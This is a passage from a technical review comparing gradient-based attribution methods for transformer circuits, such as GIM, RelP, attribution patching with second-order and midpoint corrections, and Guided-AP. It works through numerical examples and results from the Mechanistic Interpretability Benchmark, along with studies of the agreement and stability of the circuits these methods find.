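The higher temperature brings the estimate much closer to the joint effect, but makes it about 14 times too large for the first score alone. The relevant column depends on which component is patched. Patching one token's key changes only one of the scores in this example, whereas patching the query can change all of them. The joint effect is the exact effect of a single query patch, so GIM can improve fidelity for the query and reduce it for the key.

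The temperature also changes the estimates under ordinary saturation. In the earlier head with values of 3 and −1, a patch changed the first token's lead from 6 to −2 and the output by −3.51. The ordinary gradient estimated a change of −0.08, and a temperature of 2 moves the estimate to −1.45. For the reverse patch, which changes the output by 3.51, the ordinary gradient's estimate of 3.36 was nearly right, but the higher temperature gives 6.29. Kramár and colleagues' recomputed softmax gives the exact change in both directions.

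### A frozen normalization scale

GIM's second change holds the normalization divisor constant, as RelP does. The reason comes from *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, in which Rushing and Nanda (2024) replaced the outputs of individual heads on ordinary text. If a head directly adds 0.5 to the right token's logit, but replacing its output lowers that logit by only 0.2, the rest of the model has repaired 0.3. They found such repair for many heads in the later layers of several model families, although the amount varied greatly from token to token.

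Rushing and Nanda attributed a substantial share of it, possibly 30%, to normalization. For a head whose output goes straight to the final normalization, the change in the logit is

Δlogit = (S/S′ − 1) × logit + (S/S′) × ΔD,

where S and S′ are the divisors before and after the replacement and ΔD is the change in the head's direct effect. Replacing an influential head's output usually makes the residual stream shorter. The divisor falls, and everything else in the stream grows. For one head in Pythia-160M, this happened on 90.66% of the tokens where the head's direct effect was largest.

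Even a small change in the divisor matters because it rescales the whole logit. If the logit is 15, ΔD is −0.5 and S/S′ is 1.02, the normalization adds 0.30 and losing the head's contribution subtracts 0.51, for a total of −0.21. Holding the divisor constant gives an estimate of −0.5, which is a better measure of what the head contributed but a less accurate prediction of the effect of patching it.

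### Halving at products

The third change is the half rule from AttnLRP. Edin and colleagues explain it with a match score, the product of a query and a key that both depend on an input X. With X = 3 and weights of 4 and 5, the query is 12, the key is 15 and the match score is 180. Patching X to 0 lowers the score by 180.

The gradient with respect to X is the sum of a query term, 4 × 15 = 60, and a key term, 12 × 5 = 60. Multiplying this sum by 3 gives a predicted fall of 360, twice the actual 180. The query term holds the key at 15 and the key term holds the query at 12, so each term alone accounts for the full 180. GIM therefore divides the gradient by 2 where queries multiply keys, where attention weights multiply values, and at the gates in MLPs.

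As with the half rule in LRP, the correction is exact here only because both factors fall to zero:

| Patch | Exact change in product | Gradient | Halved gradient |
|---|---|---|---|
| X from 3 to 0, so both factors fall to 0 | −180 | −360 | −180 |
| Query from 12 to 0, key stays at 15 | −180 | −180 | −90 |
| Both factors from 2 to 1 | −3 | −4 | −2 |

If both factors shrink to a fraction r of their size, multiplying the gradient by (1 + r)/2 corrects it. This multiplier is one half when r = 0 but close to 1 for a small patch. In the last row it is 0.75, so the gradient and the halved gradient have errors of equal size.

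Edin and colleagues concede that dividing by 2 is too coarse, since one component may contribute mostly to the query or mostly to the key. The division halves an effect that passes through a head's values but reduces one that passes through its queries to a quarter, because the query path goes through two products.

GIM overlaps a great deal with the methods that came from LRP:

| Step | AttnLRP | RelP, Rezaei Jafari and colleagues | GIM |
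|---|---|---|---|
| Normalization | constant divisor | constant divisor | constant divisor |
| Activation function | identity rule | identity rule | ordinary gradient |
| MLP gate | half rule | half rule | half rule |
| Attention products | half rule | ordinary gradient | half rule |
| Softmax | ordinary gradient | ordinary gradient | gradient at temperature 2 |

### The Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark

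Edin and colleagues tested GIM on the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark (MIB), which Arora and colleagues also used for RelP. *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (Arad, Belinkov and colleagues, 2025) describes the benchmark. Its four tasks are indirect-object identification, two-digit arithmetic, multiple-choice questions about the colours of objects, and grade-school science questions. Its four models range from GPT-2 small to Llama 3.1 8B, and it uses only combinations of model and task where the model gets at least 75% of the answers right.

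A method gives every edge a score. The benchmark keeps the highest-scoring edges at several circuit sizes, from 0.1% of the model upward, and gives everything else its activations from the second prompt. It then computes circuit faithfulness f at each size k and summarizes the curve in two ways:

CPR = ∫₀¹ f(k) dk

CMD = ∫₀¹ |1 − f(k)| dk

CPR stands for integrated circuit performance ratio, and higher is better. CMD is the integrated circuit-model distance, the lower-is-better score from the RelP comparison.

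The two metrics favor different circuits because faithfulness can exceed 1. Suppose the right answer's logit minus the other answer's is 3 in the full model, and -3 when every component has its activation from the second prompt. A circuit that leaves out the components that reduce this difference might have a difference of 9. Its faithfulness is then (9 + 3)/(3 + 3) = 2, which raises CPR and worsens CMD.

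The averages over 11 combinations of task and model are:

| Method | CPR | CMD |
|---|---|---|
| Edge attribution patching (EAP) | 0.93 | 0.08 |
| EAP-IG, path through component activations | 1.30 | 0.10 |
| EAP-IG, path through input embeddings | 1.56 | 0.07 |
| GIM | 2.13 | 0.07 |

GIM had the highest CPR in 10 of the 11 combinations. The gain on arithmetic was small, from 0.99 to 1.09, although Edin and colleagues stress it along with the gain on the science questions. The largest relative gain was on multiple-choice questions with Qwen 2.5, where GIM's CPR was 2.47, compared with 1.16 for the better version of EAP-IG.

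On CMD, GIM is only comparable to EAP-IG. It beats the version with input embeddings in three combinations, loses in four and ties in four. Edin and colleagues suggest that GIM is better at telling helpful edges from harmful ones, which helps on CPR, where edges are ranked by signed score, but not on CMD, where they are ranked by absolute score. They also call CMD flawed because when a method correctly gives a harmful edge a large negative score, that edge is included in the circuit and lowers its faithfulness.

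The objection is partly valid for small circuits, which may include harmful edges before the helpful ones they offset. But a circuit that doubles the model's preference for the right answer is not an accurate account of the whole model, including its harmful parts. Arad and colleagues recommend CPR for finding the components that make a model perform well and CMD for explaining the whole computation. Even a suitable score might be higher for the wrong circuit, and *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?* (2026) describes tests of whether scores can be higher for the worse of two circuits of the same size.

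Edin and colleagues scored GIM on the benchmark's public test questions, but their figures for EAP and EAP-IG match those Arad and colleagues report for the private questions. If the table mixes the two sets, its small differences mean little, although a rise in CPR from 1.56 to 2.13 is probably too large for this to explain.

RelP can't be compared on CPR because Arora and colleagues reported only CMD. On the five Llama 3.1 tasks, RelP's average CMD of 0.08 is slightly better than GIM's 0.11, but the RelP figure is for the best of several variants.

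### Entries in the 2025 shared task

The shared task that Arad and colleagues summarize invited new entries to the benchmark. Three teams submitted eight methods for finding circuits, and GIM was not one of them. Mondorf, Wang and colleagues, in *BlackboxNLP-2025 MIB Shared Task*, combined the scores of existing methods. Their strongest entry averages EAP, both versions of EAP-IG and a slower method that learns which edges to remove. It had the highest CPR among the submissions on all three combinations that the team entered:

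| Combination | Combined scores | GIM |
|---|---|---|
| Indirect object, GPT-2 | 2.43 | 2.24 |
| Indirect object, Qwen 2.5 | 1.88 | 2.02 |
| Multiple choice, Qwen 2.5 | 1.19 | 2.47 |

Another team kept the EAP-IG scores and improved how it chose edges from them. An edge's score can be positive on some prompts and negative on others, so the team recomputed the scores on resampled data and dropped edges whose sign was unstable. CMD scores were strong on most of the combinations the team entered, but for Llama 3.1 on multiple-choice questions CMD was 0.45, far worse than the 0.14 of ordinary EAP-IG. Researchers could apply both ideas to GIM's scores too. Arad and colleagues found that the best method depended on the metric.

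### Token attribution and the contribution of each change

Edin and colleagues also used GIM to score input tokens, with a space as the replacement for each token. They tested seven instruction-tuned models on six datasets, including questions about Wikipedia articles, fact checking and film reviews. Comprehensiveness is the average fall in the output, as a share of the original output, while the researchers replace tokens from the highest score down. Sufficiency is the same fall when they start with the lowest scores, so a good method has high comprehensiveness and low sufficiency. AttnLRP had no implementation for Gemma, so these averages cover the five Llama and Qwen models:

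| Method | Comprehensiveness | Sufficiency |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient-times-input | 0.44 | 0.64 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.40 | 0.58 |
| DeepLIFT | 0.43 | 0.67 |
| AttnLRP | 0.69 | 0.39 |
| GIM | 0.69 | 0.36 |

DeepLIFT does no better than the plain gradient here. One likely reason is that its rules weren't designed for products of activations. GIM and AttnLRP score close to each other and far above the other methods. GIM has the higher comprehensiveness in 17 of 30 comparisons, AttnLRP in nine, and they tie in four. The results don't include the LRP variant with constant attention weights, which matched single-token removals better than AttnLRP did in You and colleagues' experiments.

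To see what each change contributes, Edin and colleagues removed them from GIM one at a time on five of the models. Averaged over the six datasets, the scores were:

| Version | Comprehensiveness | Sufficiency |
|---|---|---|
| Full GIM | 0.67 | 0.29 |
| Without the higher temperature | 0.66 | 0.32 |
| Without the constant divisor | 0.55 | 0.56 |
| Without halving | 0.36 | 0.60 |
| Plain gradient | 0.38 | 0.60 |

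Of GIM's three changes, halving matters most, though it is crude, and the constant divisor comes second. The higher temperature is the only new change, and it makes little difference. Without it, GIM is AttnLRP with an ordinary gradient at the activation functions, which probably explains why the two methods score similarly.

The effect of each change also depends on the others. When each is added to the plain gradient on its own, halving raises comprehensiveness from 0.38 to 0.49, the constant divisor raises it to 0.39, and the higher temperature lowers it to 0.37. Together they raise it to 0.67. Edin and colleagues say a deeper theoretical explanation of why each change helps is still missing.

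They ran this experiment on tokens because it takes less compute, and expected the results to apply to circuits too. The temperature result may not, because some edges act only through queries and keys, where only the softmax gradient matters. Without the same experiment on MIB, it isn't clear which change produced the gain in CPR.

### One component or several at once

Edin and colleagues use an example from the computer scientist Judea Pearl to defend the joint effect as a target. Two soldiers shoot a prisoner, and either shot alone would kill him. Stopping only one soldier doesn't save the prisoner, so testing one soldier at a time would suggest that neither caused the death. Stopping both saves him. The earlier saturation example with two inputs works the same way.

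MIB offers some evidence that exact single effects are a poor guide to circuits. For three combinations, the benchmark includes a method that patches every edge exactly, one at a time:

| Combination | CPR: exact | CPR: EAP | CPR: GIM | CMD: exact | CMD: EAP | CMD: GIM |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Indirect object, GPT-2 | 2.30 | 1.20 | 2.24 | 0.02 | 0.03 | 0.02 |
| Indirect object, Qwen 2.5 | 1.21 | 0.26 | 2.02 | 0.49 | 0.15 | 0.02 |
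| Multiple choice, Qwen 2.5 | 0.85 | 0.85 | 2.47 | 0.36 | 0.07 | 0.10 |

On GPT-2, exact patching finds circuits as good as GIM's, but on Qwen 2.5 it does much worse than GIM and, as measured by CMD, worse than its own gradient approximation. Three combinations are too few to show why.

However, the joint effect is the wrong answer for a researcher who wants to predict what happens when a patch changes only one of the interacting parts. Edin and colleagues accept this and say that the right target depends on the causal question. GIM assumes that a patch always changes all the interacting attention scores, and they call this assumption naive. The number of paths from a patch in an early layer to later attention scores grows exponentially with depth, so it is hard to know which scores will change together. They leave estimating this for each patch to future work.

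*Can Graph Learning Learn Circuits?* (2026) trains a graph neural network, which processes nodes and their connections, on models with known circuits. The motivation is that the effect of intervening on one pathway can depend on another pathway into the same component. The results are preliminary, and the paper doesn't claim to beat existing methods.

Edin and colleagues checked the higher temperature against measured joint effects. In the cases they had classified as self-repair, it approximated the effect of lowering two or three attention scores together better than the ordinary gradient did. They designed the change for these cases, so the test doesn't show how often it misleads elsewhere. They did not measure how far GIM's scores for single edges are from the exact effects, which other researchers examined in 2026.

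## Correction terms checked against exact patching, 2026

In *When Attribution Patching Lies*, Zhang and Wang compare GIM and several other estimates with exact patching of single components. Their own proposal keeps the ordinary gradient and adds the second-order Taylor term that attribution patching omits.

### The second-order term

The error of attribution patching is

Δ − AtP = ½ δ · Hδ + Φ,

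where Φ contains the third-order and higher terms. Computing the whole matrix H would take a backward pass for every entry of the activation, but the formula needs only the vector Hδ, which takes two. The first backward pass gives the gradient ∇M(a). The second differentiates the single number ∇M(a) · δ with respect to a, and the result is Hδ. H is also called the Hessian, so this is a Hessian-vector product (HVP). The corrected estimate is

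HVP estimate = δ · ∇M(a) + ½ δ · Hδ.

If H changes along the patch at a rate of at most L₃, the remaining error is at most L₃|δ|³/6. This bound is tiny for a small patch but can be large for a big one, so Zhang and Wang also divide the patch into K equal steps and apply the formula again from each intermediate activation. This lowers the bound to L₃|δ|³/(6K²) but raises the compute to 2K backward passes.

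The earlier attention head with values of 3 and −1 shows why the steps matter:

| Lead in match score | Exact change in output | Gradient | HVP, one step | HVP, five steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 to −2 | −3.51 | −0.08 | −0.39 | −3.68 |
| −2 to 6 | 3.51 | 3.36 | 13.60 | 3.63 |

A single correction step barely improves the estimate in the saturated case and makes it much worse in the other. At −2 the softmax curve bends upward, and the formula applies that same curvature to the whole patch. On a flat stretch, such as y = min(1, x) above x = 1, the first and second derivatives are both zero, so a single step adds nothing. Baehrens and colleagues encountered the same limit in 2009.

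### The reliability score

Zhang and Wang also use the correction as a warning sign. Their reliability score divides its size by the size of the original estimate:

R = |½ δ · Hδ| / |δ · ∇M(a)|.

A high score marks an estimate as untrustworthy. The two patches in the table have scores of 4.0 and 3.0, so both estimates look untrustworthy, although the gradient was nearly right for the second. The score can also be low when the estimate is wrong. It is only 0.15 for the GELU neuron that moves from 2 to −1, yet the gradient overestimates the change by about half.

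On Pythia-410M, the researchers used the score to look for estimates that were off by more than 50%. A threshold of 0.3 flagged 40% of the components and caught 89% of the bad estimates, but only 36% of the flagged components had bad estimates. This is a reasonable trade-off for a filter, since a missed error does more harm than a false alarm. The score was much more accurate when they left out the quarter of components with the smallest effects.

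The one-step correction improves the estimate for head 11 in layer 4 of GPT-2 small, which helps detect the repeated name in the indirect-object task. The head's exact effect is 0.765, the seventh largest of 144 heads, but attribution patching estimates 0.174 and ranks it 27th. Its reliability score is 1.32. The correction raises the estimate to 0.404 and the rank to 12th.

Zhang and Wang recommend screening every component with attribution patching, flagging some by their scores, and correcting only those. But computing the score already includes computing the one-step correction, so flagging saves compute only if the flagged components are then corrected with a slower method, such as the five-step version or an exact patch.

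### Errors on the most important heads

The main experiment used GPT-2, Pythia, Qwen2.5, Gemma 2 and Llama 3.1 models with 124 million to 9 billion parameters. The tasks were indirect-object identification, naming a year later than a given one, and completing facts. For the last two tasks, the second prompt replaced one early token with a random token. The metric was the log probability of the correct next token.

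For each prompt, Zhang and Wang took the five heads with the largest exact effects, averaged the absolute errors of the estimates for those heads, and divided that average by the range of the exact effects. The table gives this top-5 relative error as a percentage for seven of the 14 model-task combinations. Integrated gradients here moves one head at a time, in ten steps.

| Model and task | Attribution patching | HVP, one step | HVP, five steps | Integrated gradients | GIM |
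|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, indirect object | 18.07 | 12.00 | 2.97 | 3.30 | 54.71 |
| GPT-2, later year | 44.06 | 33.80 | 23.33 | 32.98 | 41.35 |
| Pythia-410M, indirect object | 22.34 | 47.48 | 18.03 | 17.26 | 34.07 |
| Gemma-2-2B, facts | 51.71 | 43.16 | 40.66 | 40.57 | 77.68 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, indirect object | 19.78 | 8.42 | 3.54 | not run | 30.56 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, facts | 53.19 | 50.50 | 48.69 | not run | 71.35 |
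| Gemma-2-9B, facts | 60.82 | 56.97 | 56.93 | not run | 89.50 |

The five-step correction was more accurate than attribution patching in all 13 combinations tested. On Llama-3.1-8B, it removed 82% of the error on the indirect-object task but less than 10% on the facts task. A single-step correction increased the error only for Pythia-410M on the indirect-object task, where the patches are too large for a second-order formula to approximate well, as in the second row of the softmax example.

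The integrated gradients errors are puzzling because only one head changes at a time, so the error should approach zero as the number of steps grows. Yet it was 40.57% for Gemma-2-2B on facts, and on Pythia-410M it was 17.26% with ten steps and 18.47% with 35. A coarse integral can't explain an error that doesn't shrink with more steps. The estimates and the exact runs probably differ in some other way, perhaps in what each changes. The table is therefore more reliable for ranking the methods than for judging the size of their errors.

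### One correction for all heads

Two backward passes for each head would take more compute than patching the head exactly, which needs one forward pass. The correction is worthwhile only if one calculation serves many heads. Zhang and Wang's appendix describes such a calculation, which multiplies H by the patch differences of all components together and then reads off each component's part:

½ δᵢ · (Hδ)ᵢ = ½ δᵢ · Hᵢᵢδᵢ + ½ Σⱼ≠ᵢ δᵢ · Hᵢⱼδⱼ.

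Only the first term on the right applies to patching component i alone. The others describe interactions with components that an exact patch of i doesn't replace.

For y = x₁x₂ and a move from (1, 1) to (0, 0), setting either input alone to 0 lowers y by 1, which the gradient predicts exactly. The separate correction is correctly zero, but the shared calculation adds 0.5 to each score, making both −0.5. Integrated gradients and the half rule also give −0.5, which correctly divides the joint effect between the inputs but is wrong for a single patch. The head results suggest that these interactions are usually small enough for the correction to still help.

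For the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark, Zhang and Wang computed the correction separately for each edge. The five-step version beat both edge attribution patching and EAP-IG on CPR and CMD in five of six combinations. For Qwen 2.5 on the indirect-object task, its CPR was 1.76, compared with 1.21 for patching every edge exactly. If the corrected scores were close to the exact effects, choosing edges by either should give nearly the same circuit and a similar CPR. The two figures may come from different test questions, but the gap is large.

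### GIM on single heads

GIM was significantly worse than plain attribution patching in 12 of the 13 combinations of model and task that Zhang and Wang tested. The exception was GPT-2 on the later-year task. Rescaling GIM's scores wouldn't fix this, because its rankings were worse too. On the facts task with Llama-3.1-8B, attribution patching found 46.2% of the five most important heads, while GIM found 24.4%.

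Zhang and Wang's explanation is that GIM is designed to find faithful circuits rather than to estimate the effects of single components. This is consistent with Edin and colleagues' aim of estimating joint effects and with the earlier invented examples, in which GIM often moved an estimate away from the effect of a single patch.

The result may not apply to GIM as Edin and colleagues designed it, though. Zhang and Wang say they followed the public implementation, but they describe only the change to the softmax and don't mention the constant divisor or the halving. A smaller experiment in their appendix also points the other way. It used 20 prompts on Pythia-410M and measured errors over the heads and neurons in general, not just the top five:

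| Method | Error on heads (%) | Error on neurons, patched before the activation function (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Attribution patching | 4.4 | 35.2 |
| AtP\* | 2.9 | 33.8 |
| GIM | 2.6 | 31.4 |
| HVP, one step | 1.0 | 11.7 |

Here GIM and AtP\* both improve on the plain gradient. GIM may improve the estimates for the many weak heads and worsen them for the few strong ones, but the two experiments differ in too many ways to be sure.

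The main table leaves out AtP\* and RelP, and the stated reason is that they work at a different granularity. That is hard to accept for AtP\*, which the appendix scores on single heads. RelP has no score anywhere in the paper, although its formula applies to a single head as easily as to a whole attention layer. None of the three groups (Zhang and Wang, Rezaei Jafari and colleagues, and Edin and colleagues) scored RelP, GIM and a second-order correction on the same components, so it is still unknown whether propagation rules or correction terms come closer to exact patching.

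### Local and downstream curvature

Zhang and Wang argue that most of the error comes from how the rest of the network responds to a patch, not from curvature at the patched component. They call earlier repairs, including AtP\* and GIM, structurally incomplete because these supposedly use only local curvature. As evidence, they compare the second derivative of a neuron's activation function, f″(z), with that of the final metric. The metric's second derivative was 2 to 66 times larger, the two were almost uncorrelated, and a correction based on f″(z) alone had an error of more than 750%.

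This comparison doesn't settle the matter. If M is the metric as a function of the neuron's output f(z), the chain rule gives

d²M/dz² = M′(f) × f″(z) + M″(f) × f′(z)².

Even if all the curvature came from the neuron itself, f″(z) would need to be multiplied by M′(f), the slope of the metric with respect to the neuron's output. That slope varies in size and sign across neurons, so f″(z) alone was unlikely to match.

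Other results in the same paper suggest that most of the error for neurons comes from the neuron's own activation function. Exact patching gives the same effect before and after this function, because the neuron's input affects the model only through its output. But in Pythia-2.8B, the median error of attribution patching was 35.4% before the activation function and 6.2% after it. For the output of an attention head, all the error must arise downstream, because the head's own softmax comes before the patched value.

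The label "local" also doesn't fit most of the earlier methods. GIM changes the softmax, the products and the normalization in every layer the backward pass crosses, and RelP changes the normalization and the activation functions in every layer. GradDrop blocks each layer in turn. Only the recomputed softmax in AtP\* is confined to the patched component.

A more important difference is how the methods treat small patches. The second-order correction shrinks with the square of the patch size, so it barely changes an estimate where the gradient is already accurate. RelP and GIM use the same altered multiplier for patches of every size, so they can make an accurate estimate worse.

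### Learning the errors from a few exact runs

Exact patches can also show how wrong the estimates are for components that haven't been patched. Zhang and colleagues' Guided-AP uses the errors in its estimates for patched components to correct its estimates for the rest.

For a single prompt, Guided-AP runs 256 exact patches on each layer. It sorts the neurons by the size of their estimates, divides them into eight equal groups and patches eight neurons from each. It then adds the median error of these 64 neurons, as a correction, to the estimate for every neuron it doesn't patch. The other 192 patches go to the neurons with the largest estimates. The correction works when most errors in a layer have the same sign. In roughly half of the layers and prompts tested on Gemma-2-9B, at least three quarters of the errors had the same sign.

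The baseline uses the same running time to patch more of the neurons with the largest estimates and applies no correction. On three layers of Gemma-2-9B, with 14,336 neurons each, Guided-AP reduced the average absolute error by 17% on the indirect-object task, 20% on subject-verb agreement and 26% on facts. The reductions were 11 to 24% on Qwen3-14B and 14 to 18% on Qwen3-32B. The sample has to be representative. When the median error came from the neurons with the largest estimates instead, the correction increased the error in eight of nine settings.

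Adding the same number to every unpatched neuron doesn't change their order, so this version of Guided-AP can't move up an important neuron that the gradient ranked too low. Both it and the baseline already found nearly all of the ten most important neurons.

Zhang and colleagues also timed other corrections on 30 prompts per task, again without RelP or GIM. These are the results for the indirect-object task on Gemma-2-9B, with the error as a share of the total exact effect:

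| Method | Error (%) | Seconds per layer |
|---|---|---|
| Attribution patching | 1.47 | 0.29 |
| Exact patches of the largest estimates | 1.29 | 2.61 |
| AtP\* and exact patches | 1.29 | 3.46 |
| HVP, one step, on 256 neurons | 1.32 | 18.69 |
| HVP, five steps, on 256 neurons | 1.31 | 169.23 |
| Guided-AP | 0.95 | 2.69 |
| Exact patches of all neurons | 0 | 125.24 |

The HVP methods corrected fewer than 2% of the neurons, so most of their remaining error comes from neurons they didn't correct, and their accuracy can't be judged from this table. The table does show that correcting 256 neurons separately in five steps took longer than patching all 14,336 exactly. In another of the paper's experiments, one Hessian-vector product took about as long as 15 exact patches, partly because a GPU can run many patches in one batch.

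The second version of Guided-AP corrects its estimates using errors measured on earlier prompts. Zhang and colleagues made 1,600 exact patches of attention heads over 50 prompts and computed the average error of each head's estimate. They then added that error to the head's average estimate on 100 new prompts, without more patching. On prompts about facts, the correction reduced the error in the estimated average effects by 75% on Qwen3-8B and 79% on Qwen2.5-7B.

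These figures are larger than the 17 to 26% partly because the comparison is with uncorrected attribution patching, not with exact patches that take the same time. The researchers project that the correction needs about 500 to 2,700 prompts before it beats using the same compute for exact patches. On subject-verb agreement they could not establish a gain, and on the indirect-object task with Qwen2.5-7B the error rose by 52%. The likely reason is that they had patched heads mainly on prompts where the estimates were large, and the errors there were not typical of the rest.

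### Gradients at the midpoint

Attribution patching takes its slope at the start of the patch. Tanyel and Ayvaz (2026), in *Whose Effect Is It?*, prove that the slope halfway between the two activations leaves only a third-order error. With m for the midpoint, the exact effect is

M(m + δ/2) − M(m − δ/2).

When both terms are expanded around the midpoint m, their second-order parts are equal and cancel in the subtraction. One gradient at the midpoint therefore removes the same leading error as a Hessian-vector product at the start. For the attention head with values of 3 and −1, the midpoint estimates for the two patches are −3.36 and 3.36, and the exact changes are −3.51 and 3.51.

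Tanyel and Ayvaz needed this result to explain why swapping one learned direction of an activation can change the output more than swapping the whole activation. They tested it on the last layer's output at the final token, where only the last normalization and the conversion to logits remain. Nanda had found that normalization made ordinary gradient estimates poor there. Across thirteen models, the midpoint estimate's typical error ranged from 0.05% to 3.8% of the exact effect.

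They also checked the theory on sets where every pair of prompts appears in both directions. Averaging the ordinary estimates over both directions amounts to averaging the slopes at the two ends of the patch. In theory, the midpoint error should be half as large as the error of that average and have the opposite sign. The signs were opposite in 880 of 882 cases, and the median ratio was −0.52. Gemma-2-9B, which they left out of both results, fitted less well because it compresses its final logits into a limited range. When pairs appeared in only one direction, the ordinary gradient was more accurate on one task in each Llama model.

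The midpoint gradient isn't a direct replacement for attribution patching. Setting components halfway between their two values one at a time takes a forward and a backward pass for each component, which is more computation than exact patching. Moving all the components halfway together takes only one forward and one backward pass in total, but it brings back the interaction errors of a shared path.

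The midpoint gradient is more useful for methods that already average gradients along a path. *What Drives Representation Steering?* (2026) uses it in EAP-IG, where the original code takes the gradient at the end of each of T steps. Using the midpoint of each step instead makes the integral's error fall as 1/T² rather than 1/T, with no extra compute. For the attention head's move from 6 to −2, five gradients at the ends of the steps give −3.77 and five at the midpoints give −3.55. The exact value is −3.51.

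The five-step HVP correction gave −3.68 for the same patch and needed ten backward passes. Under Zhang and Wang's assumption about H, the error bound for K midpoint gradients is L₃|δ|³/(24K²), a quarter of the bound for their K-step correction. Integrated gradients with midpoint sampling is therefore the most important baseline for the multi-step correction.

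## Agreement, stability and randomized controls in language models, 2025 to 2026

Vision researchers tested saliency maps indirectly, for example by checking whether a map changed when the network's weights changed. Researchers have since run similar tests on language models, mostly on circuits and features rather than on patching scores.

### EAP-IG and RelP on the same prompts

Li and Subramani compared the two methods on models with 2 to 4 billion parameters. Their tasks were addition, Boolean logic, indirect-object identification and three sets of multiple-choice questions, with 1,000 prompts each. For each prompt, they kept the highest-scoring 10% of attention heads and MLP blocks. A task's circuit consisted of the components kept for at least half of its prompts.

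On the same prompt, the two methods' scores had an average rank correlation of only 0.36. Li and Subramani compared circuits using the Jaccard index, which is the number of components in both circuits divided by the number in at least one. The index is 1 for identical circuits.

| Circuits compared | Overlap |
|---|---|
| EAP-IG and RelP, same task, heads and MLP blocks | 0.23 |
| EAP-IG and RelP, same task, neurons | 0.16 |
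| EAP-IG on two different tasks, heads and MLP blocks | 0.56 |

Changing the method altered a circuit more than changing the task did. The high overlap between tasks arises partly because EAP-IG selects mostly MLP blocks. Gemma 2 2B has 208 heads and 26 MLP blocks, and on an average addition prompt nearly all of EAP-IG's top 24 components were MLP blocks. Any two selections of 24 blocks from 26 have an overlap of at least 0.85, whatever the tasks. RelP selected more heads, which made up 81% of its circuit on the indirect-object task in this model, compared with 5% of EAP-IG's.

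The low correlation means that the two methods can't both be highly accurate. If each had a rank correlation of r with the same exact effects, their correlation with each other would be at least 2r² − 1. For a correlation of 0.36, r can be at most 0.82, so at least one method must have a correlation of 0.82 or lower with the exact effects on a typical prompt. This doesn't show which one, and both could be much worse. Li and Subramani did not compare either method with exact patching, although for Gemma 2 2B it would take only 234 extra forward passes per prompt.

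The limit also assumes that both methods estimate the same effect. RelP took its gradient on the corrupted prompt, so it estimated the effect of denoising, whereas EAP-IG averaged gradients at five points along the line between the two prompts. Li and Subramani also followed Arora and colleagues in holding RelP's attention weights constant, so the disagreement doesn't come only from the rules for normalization and MLPs. They ignored the signs of the RelP scores when they computed the correlation. If they kept the signs of the EAP-IG scores, that mismatch alone would lower the correlation.

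### Circuits for other tasks

Li and Subramani then set each task's circuit to zero and measured accuracy on all six tasks. Their specificity gap is the accuracy a task loses without its own circuit, minus its average loss without another task's circuit. In percentage points, the average gaps were:

| Units in the circuit | EAP-IG | RelP |
|---|---|---|
| Heads and MLP blocks | 0.7 | 5.4 |
| Neurons | 29.4 | 26.8 |

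For heads and MLP blocks, removing another task's circuit often did about as much damage as removing the task's own circuit. RelP's larger gap comes from the two Gemma models, where it was about 13 points, while in the other three models it was close to zero.

This resembles the image methods that produced almost the same map for a cat and a dog, but the scores may still be right. If every task needs the same MLP blocks, exact patching would select them too. Removing the components that two tasks' circuits shared hurt performance most on every task except addition, where removing the components found only in the addition circuit caused most of the loss.

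Neuron circuits were more specific but less consistent. About 4% of the neurons selected on a single prompt also belonged to the task's circuit, compared with 89% of components for EAP-IG and 78% for RelP.

Li and Subramani also removed random sets with the same number and mix of components as each circuit. The extra accuracy loss from removing the circuit instead of a random set was 56% of the model's original accuracy for EAP-IG and 11% for RelP. However, when a circuit contains nearly all the MLP blocks, too few remain to make a random set with the same mix, so the comparison may favour EAP-IG. For neurons, which are not in short supply, the figures were 49% for EAP-IG and 50% for RelP.

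### Stability across prompts

A method can also give different circuits for two samples of the same task. In *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2025) measured how much edge scores vary between prompts. When they patched the edges of GPT-2 small exactly, the standard deviation of an edge's effect was often about half its mean. For edge attribution patching (EAP), the standard deviation often exceeded the mean.

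Méloux and colleagues attribute the difference to noise from the gradient estimate. But in their plots, the EAP scores generally had both a smaller standard deviation and a smaller mean than the exact effects. If an exact effect has a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of 0.5, the ratio of standard deviation to mean is 0.5. An estimate with a mean of 0.2 and a standard deviation of 0.3 has a ratio of 1.5, even though it varies less. Gradients that saturate on some prompts but not others could produce this pattern.

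For the circuits, they drew 100 new sets of prompts from each original set, allowing repeats, and ran EAP-IG on each. This procedure is called bootstrap resampling. The table shows the average overlap between circuits and the share of prompts on which a circuit's answer differed from the full model's:

| Model | Task | Overlap | Different answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | Indirect object | 0.67 | 11% |
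| GPT-2 small | Subject-verb agreement | 1.00 | 8% |
| Llama 3.2 1B | Indirect object | 0.39 | 66% |
| Llama 3.2 1B | Subject-verb agreement | 0.66 | 80% |
| Llama 3.2 1B | Later year | 0.42 | 21% |
| Llama 3.2 1B Instruct | Indirect object | 0.34 | 69% |
| Llama 3.2 1B Instruct | Subject-verb agreement | 0.69 | 75% |
| Llama 3.2 1B Instruct | Later year | 0.33 | 21% |

The average overlap was 0.56. Méloux and colleagues tentatively suggest 0.8 as the minimum for calling a circuit stable, and only one row reaches it. That row is hard to interpret because the paper also reports that its circuits have a KL divergence of zero from the full model, which should mean that they always give the same answer as the full model.

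Some of the instability may come from very small circuits. In a related experiment on the instruction-tuned Llama model, the indirect-object circuits had only 3 to 12 edges, and replacing one edge in a six-edge circuit lowers the overlap to 0.71. Circuits that usually give a different answer from the model are also poor evidence about the stability of good ones. The later-year circuits are more worrying because they matched the model on 79% of prompts but had overlaps of only 0.33 and 0.42.

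The method's settings also affected which circuits it found. Méloux and colleagues varied several settings at once and found 330 circuits for the later-year task in GPT-2 small. Only 464 of the model's 32,491 edges appeared in any of these circuits, so the choice of edges was far from random, but just seven edges appeared in more than 80% of the circuits.

*All Circuits Lead to Rome* (2026) reports that EAP's circuits change when only the names in the indirect-object prompts change. By contrast, *Where Animacy Lives in Large Language Models* (2026) reports overlaps of 0.8 to 1.0 among the circuits found with three sets of prompts in each of four models. Méloux and colleagues left the stability of RelP and GIM to future work.

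### Different circuits for the same computation

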